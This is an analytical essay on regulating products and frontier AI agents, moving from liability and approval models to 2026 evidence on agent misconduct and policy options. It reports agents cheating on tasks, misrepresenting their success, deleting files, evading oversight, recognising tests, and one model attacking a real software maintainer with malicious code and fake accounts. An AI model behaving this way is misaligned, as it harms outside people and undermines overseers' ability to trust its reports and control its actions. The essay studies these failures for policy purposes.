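An unregulated firm would start selling a product at once and never withdraw it. If the firm earns the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm from a bad one solves this problem without requiring approval. But some products also benefit people who don't pay for them, as when a vaccine protects the buyer's neighbours. Under full liability, the firm would pay for all the harm but earn only part of the benefit, so it would give up on too many promising products.

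Approval controls when sales start, but the firm still decides how long to keep testing. Henry and colleagues find that the best combination depends on how much of the benefit goes to others:

- If others get a small share, the regulator should use all three tools. Approval and withdrawal follow the ideal thresholds, and liability discourages the firm from testing weak products for too long.
- If others get a large share, the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient than the ideal about both approval and withdrawal, so that the firm keeps testing.

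American law fits this theory only loosely. The Supreme Court protected the makers of approved medical devices from certain lawsuits in 2008 but refused drug companies similar protection in 2009. Yet Henry and colleagues count drugs among the products with large benefits to others. They also see lenient aircraft certification as support for their theory. A 2015 official audit found that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. A shortage of staff or too much trust in the industry would explain this leniency equally well.

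The model assumes that firms can pay what they owe and that test results are public, though Henry and colleagues mention Vioxx as a case in which evidence of harm went unreported. It also assumes that a product stays either good or bad for as long as it exists. If a firm keeps changing the product, evidence about last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's, and the thresholds would have to start again with each major change.

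The basic model assumes that withdrawal is free. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) considers activities that are costly to undo, such as mergers. Authorities learn a merger's full effect only after the companies have combined, and separating them again is expensive. The paper identifies conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision, so the power to review a product later is not always an advantage.

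### Who looks for the harm

All these rules need someone to look for harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) ask whether that should be the firm or the regulator. In their model, the regulator can investigate a product only once it is on sale. The firm can investigate earlier, but only with resources it would otherwise use to develop the product. The task should mainly go to whichever of them can do it more cheaply. Figueroa and colleagues suggest giving it to regulators in aerospace, where methods for evaluating harm are well established, and to firms for digital platforms and pricing algorithms, which outsiders find hard to assess.

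Giving firms a reason to investigate whether their products cause harm is difficult. Suppose a product would earn £100 million. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines those with proven harm, a firm that investigates can only lose. If the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown but takes the full £100 million when harm is proven, the firm earns nothing whether the harm is unknown or proven. The firm has a reason to investigate only if the regulator would otherwise ban the product and the fine for proven harm leaves the firm some profit, for example £40 million.

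The simple calculation therefore leaves out one advantage of a ban that evidence can lift, which is that the ban can make firms produce the evidence. But the regulator in this model cares about consumers and ignores profits, so with lower fines it bans some products that would have done more good than harm.

Competition makes each firm investigate harm less, since time spent looking for it helps rivals win the market. The total amount of investigation can still rise because several firms are looking, especially if luck largely decides who wins. The model mainly concerns products that a firm cannot easily change once it finds a fault, such as asbestos. A software firm that can repair the fault has more reason to look for it, because it may keep the product and the profit.

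## What is known about frontier agents and how present rules treat them

A frontier agent is a system that uses one of the most capable AI models to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It changes whenever its developer replaces that model, which the leading developers now do every few months, and sometimes within weeks. A drug regulator can spend a year on a review because the molecule does not change in the meantime, but an agent could change several times during a review of that length.

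### A year's review and three newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the beginning of May 2026. AISI says it had results for GPT-5.6 Sol by July and for GPT-6 Astra by 28 September. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, dates its report on GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, seven weeks later. A regulator that began a 12-month review of GPT-5.5 in May would still have had five months to go in early December, with three newer models already out.

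Some updates may be small enough not to need a new review, but a regulator can't tell which ones from the version number. In Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, two Google models with reports six days apart, cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of cheating in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

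*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences in more dangerous conduct. The AISI researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. A regulator who had approved Opus 4.8 could not have predicted Mythos 5's behaviour from it, or Mythos 5.1's from that of Mythos 5.

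A model can also behave well in one test and badly in another. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in those exercises, but it attempted forbidden shortcuts in 11.4% of 475 runs in AISI's earlier tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### The July incident

AISI built the 100 exercises because of an accident in its own laboratory. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems on 28 July 2026. The institute had been testing how well models could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off.

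Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

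During the run, the model's written reasoning described the maintainer as part of the simulation. To test whether missing information had caused this mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run in a simulated environment and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but even with all 16, it still attacked in every replay.

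An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the attack continued in 3 of 25 replays. The researchers had put this instruction in the model's summary of its own earlier work, and an instruction from the user might work better. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, while the seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

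A regulator therefore can't learn what an agent will do by asking it, and asking afterwards what it did is not much better. UK AISI reported that in its cheating tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half of the time.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning" because the invalid arguments they found in the models' answers all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since it comes largely from text the models produced about themselves, but the attack rates do not depend on whether the explanation is correct.

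### From hacking exercises to ordinary work

Anthropic examined four similar incidents in tests built by an outside partner. It considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where most customers never ask an agent to break into anything. But during the tests, one of its models published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and another deleted a real company's records.

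The best figures from ordinary work are much less dramatic. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded oversight in about another 2%, though the two groups may overlap. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. At a 2% rate, a company with 1,000 sessions a week would have about 20 with serious misrepresentations, and someone would have to read more than the agents' own summaries to find them.

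Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and classifies 121 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so the reports don't show how often agents cause harm. They do suggest that irreversible damage happens outside laboratories.

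### What tests before release missed

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's later exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not detect a problem this serious. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

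Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it built its own version of such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's rates for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. The two organisations counted different acts in different scenarios, so both may be right, but a regulator with a limit of 5% would approve Mythos 5.1 on AISI's test and refuse it on Anthropic's.

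The rates may also be low because newer models recognise the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of AISI's exercises that someone might be testing its conduct. The later Anthropic models did so far more often, and AISI can't tell how much of their improvement would persist outside a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have behaved better if it had believed the results it was receiving were real. It stated in 89% of its runs that they were fabricated.

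Tests of one agent at a time can mislead as well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% copied a teammate's cheating after seeing the work accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Drug trials can similarly miss dangers that arise only when medicines are combined, but doctors can look up what else a patient takes, whereas an agent's developer may not know which other agents it will meet.

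### Harm that nobody notices for months

AISI noticed its own incident during routine testing, but Anthropic was slower to find its incidents. It first searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. By the time this incident was detected, about seven months after it happened, newer models had replaced the one involved. A wider search of 481 million records found no other incident of similar severity.

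An investigator can search for a harm that nobody reported, which no drug company could do, because an agent leaves a record of nearly every step. But somebody has to think of looking, and the victim may not know whom to ask. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes an October 2026 evaluation, run by the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff. The research group had no part in the evaluation, and no private data leaked.

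Even after an incident is discovered, the first explanation may be wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to the test set-up and to the model's belief that its targets were simulated. After weeks of further work, it withdrew that claim and concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards treating real systems as simulated. AISI's full investigation appeared on 23 October, 12 weeks after the discovery. By then, AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

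### Why rules about decisions fit agents badly

A landlord might tell an agent to find a tenant by Friday. The agent chooses where to advertise, reads 140 enquiries, answers 12 of them and arranges five viewings. Each of the 128 people who receive no answer may have missed out on a home because of software, but nobody refused them anything, so they have no decision to contest under Article 22C of the British law. The agent also makes dozens of smaller choices, such as which words in an enquiry to treat as a sign of trouble, and none of them looks consequential on its own.

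Some of the people affected never contacted the landlord. If the agent advertised on only one website, people who use another have no way of finding out. The software maintainer in AISI's incident had applied for nothing and had no relationship with AISI or Anthropic, so a right to notice, explanation and appeal would have been useless until the attack was over.

Human review is difficult too. The ICO expects a reviewer to look at a decision before it takes effect, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Approving every step removes most of the benefit of using an agent. If a person reviews only the final result, it is too late to prevent actions such as sending messages or deleting files.

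It is also unclear who is responsible. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The landlord chose the purpose, but the agent chose most of the means, using a model from one company inside a product from another. In AISI's incident, Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had chosen the test conditions. In Anthropic's own incidents, a partner had built the exercises and a configuration error left internet access open. In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use, but acknowledged that dividing this responsibility along the supply chain can be hard.

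The British regulator opened a call for evidence in October 2026 on how businesses control agents. Until its guidance is final, a business that uses agents has to apply a draft written mainly for software that produces a score.

### Bans and duties in present rules

The main European and American rules for advanced AI combine several designs, but none requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it.

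| Rule | Design | Who checks before use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on named practices | Mostly flat bans | Nobody | In force since February 2025, with a further ban added in 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Safeguards | Usually the provider itself | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Safeguards, with a power to order withdrawal | The developer | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
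| California's frontier-model law | Safeguards | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier-model law | Safeguards | The developer | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary safeguards | Outside auditors, who examine internal controls | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans practices such as social scoring and the use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It permits high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or scoring borrowers, if the provider manages risks, keeps records, tests accuracy and allows for human oversight. Providers of most such systems assess their own compliance. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning may change without one in ways the provider set out at the start. The FDA's predetermined change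 control plans are similar.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties for systems used in fields such as lending and recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were not ready. A ban on a named act doesn't require a standard for adequate testing, which helps explain why legislators could extend the bans while delaying the duties.

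An agent is high-risk only if somebody intends it for a listed use. A general agent that can book travel or write code is not high-risk merely because it could also rank job applicants. An employer that starts using it to rank applicants can become its legal "provider" and take on the heavier duties. This formally closes a gap, but the employer first has to notice that its legal category has changed, which many employers in New York and Britain failed to do under simpler rules.

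California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models. California's 2025 law makes the biggest developers publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and generally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours. Reports made this quickly may need correction, as Anthropic's revised explanation shows, so a first report under either law should be treated as provisional. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped this prohibition and followed California's approach.

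The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. New York City's bias audits suggest this matters, because auditors there had so much freedom over what to leave out that a published ratio could mean very little.

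### Approval before use

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considered what such a regime could borrow from the regulation of medicines.

The evidence from 2026 supplies a good argument for a licensing agency. Anthropic's checks did not reveal the problem with Mythos 5, and a developer that finds such a problem late has a commercial reason to hope it is rare. A licensing agency would see every company's test results and could apply what it learned from one company's accident to the next company's model. AISI did something close to this when it used exercises inspired by the Mythos 5 incident to find the 32% rate in GPT-6 Astra, but it lacks the legal power to stop a release that a licensing agency would have.

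Approval would be most valuable for models whose files anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Two of these developers are Chinese, so an American or European licence requirement would leave their models available from abroad.

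Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI, and later events support their doubts. They ask what the regulated product would be. Anthropic's general-release models come with cyber safeguards that testers switch off. A licence for the model alone would therefore cover something most customers never use, but a regulator that licensed the whole product would learn little about what happens when its safeguards fail. They also say the harms are deeply uncertain. In early 2026 a regulator would have had to devise the test that Anthropic had not thought of. Their other doubts are that risks can spread from one system to another, which Vaid has since observed among agents, and that many parties share the work of building and running AI, as the misconfigured exercises illustrate.

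Timing is also a problem, because if a new model arrives every seven weeks and a review takes three months, the approved version is always out of date. Supporters can answer that a regulator could run automated tests in days and reserve longer reviews for large changes. That would reduce the delay, but interpreting the results was the slow part of AISI's work. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of most of its comparison with the original incident because the model so often treated its surroundings as simulated. An agency with a two-week deadline would have had to accept or refuse the model without working out what its results meant.

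Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, which might later make approval workable. Similarly, Anthropic supports a coordinated slowing of frontier development partly because it hopes safety research would then have time to catch up.

### Safeguards

The same incidents also support the case for safeguards. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the partner had cut the exercises off from the internet as intended. It also found that the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied in depth. Like the hard limits on trading programs, these protections do not depend on knowing why a model behaves as it does, and a company can keep them in place when it replaces the model.

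But all of these incidents happened in tests that lacked some of the protections. In Anthropic's case this was a mistake, since the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Knight Capital also had a limit that was not connected to anything. The partner's exercises would probably have complied with a law that requires safeguards but not testing, because on paper they were isolated. Anthropic has also found that some forms of automated monitoring can miss serious misconduct.

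Supporters reply that an inspector can try to reach the internet from inside a supposedly closed system and get a clear answer the same day, whereas predicting a model's conduct across all its uses remains an open research problem. The accord's auditors could run such checks before the minimum standards arrive. AISI and Anthropic have tightened their test environments since the summer, which took much less time than explaining the model's behaviour.

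The analogy with trading is limited, because an agent's work can seldom be reduced to a price and a size. The landlord's agent needs the internet, a mailbox and perhaps a bank account to be useful, so the landlord cannot simply isolate it. He can cap its spending, stop it from deleting files and restrict which accounts it can use, but no numerical limit would detect that it ignores enquiries from people with foreign names. He would have to compare outcomes across groups, and few landlords have enough applicants to do that.

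Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misconduct is low, and lists ways its assessment could be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a weakness that AISI's findings two months later made look important. Publishing such self-assessments helps experts challenge a developer, but it does little for the 128 people who never heard from the landlord.

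### Bans on named acts

Legislators could combine the two designs by prohibiting a short list of acts, such as entering a computer system without permission or creating a false identity to deceive somebody, and using safeguards for everything else an agent does. The bans would still apply to each new version of a model because they describe conduct rather than the model.

Breaking into computers is already a crime, but the offence usually requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised, and neither AISI nor Anthropic intended an attack. A new ban would therefore have to hold operators responsible regardless of intent, which could discourage the testing that exposed the problem. Lower penalties for operators who take reasonable precautions and report quickly might preserve the incentive to test. A ban also does not stop the agent by itself. Mythos 5 continued in some replays after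 an explicit instruction, so operators would still need technical limits to comply.

### Approval for named high-stakes uses

A regulator could also approve particular uses, such as deciding loan applications or controlling part of a power grid, and rely on safeguards for general agents. Testing is more realistic when the use is narrow. A lender can replay thousands of old applications to see what the agent would have decided, and the regulator knows whom a mistake would hurt. Legislators could adopt the EU's existing list of high-risk uses for this purpose.

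However, the lender's supplier may replace the underlying model without changing the use. AISI's figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 show how much can change between models that their developer considered roughly comparable. The approval would therefore need to lapse, or require the tests to be repeated, whenever the supplier replaces the model. Displacement is harder to prevent, because an employee who finds the approved system slow can paste an application into a general agent and ask what to do. Records of the agent's actions could help an inspector find this, provided the employee used a company account.

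### Pre-approved ranges of change

Repeated tests would be less of a burden if the regulator agreed in advance what a new version must achieve, as the FDA does for a few AI devices. If an approval had allowed any new model that cheats in no more than 5% of runs on Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would have passed without delay in November. Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, would have needed a separate review.

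A fixed minimum score does not protect against a model that behaves well only on tests. Developers also have an incentive to train for any score that decides a release. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which helps. A regulator would still want to compare the score with records of real use.

Very low limits also take many test runs to verify. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even a 0.1% rate would mean 100 failures a month for a company whose agents face the same dangerous situation 100,000 times a month.

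### Permissions that widen with evidence

The easiest way to gather this much evidence is to collect it while the agent works. A company could first allow an agent to read invoices and suggest payments, then to pay amounts up to £100, and later larger amounts as its record improves. Early mistakes would cost little, and evidence from real use would mostly avoid the problem of models that can detect when they are being tested.

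An agent's permissions can widen faster if it handles more invoices. An agent that handles 2,000 a week reaches 3,000 in eleven days, while one that handles 50 a week at a small company takes more than a year. If the developer replaces the model every seven weeks, eight new versions will have arrived by then. If each version has to start the count again, the small company's agent never gets beyond the first stage.

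The company could let a new version inherit its predecessor's permissions after the two have worked side by side for a while and produced the same results. That would be reasonable for routine invoices but less so for rare events, since two versions can agree on thousands of ordinary payments and differ on the one fraudulent request. A small trial may also miss problems that appear at scale. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when no neighbour did, so a company that tested a single agent could have widened its permissions because of its good record and seen cheating only after connecting it to 255 others.
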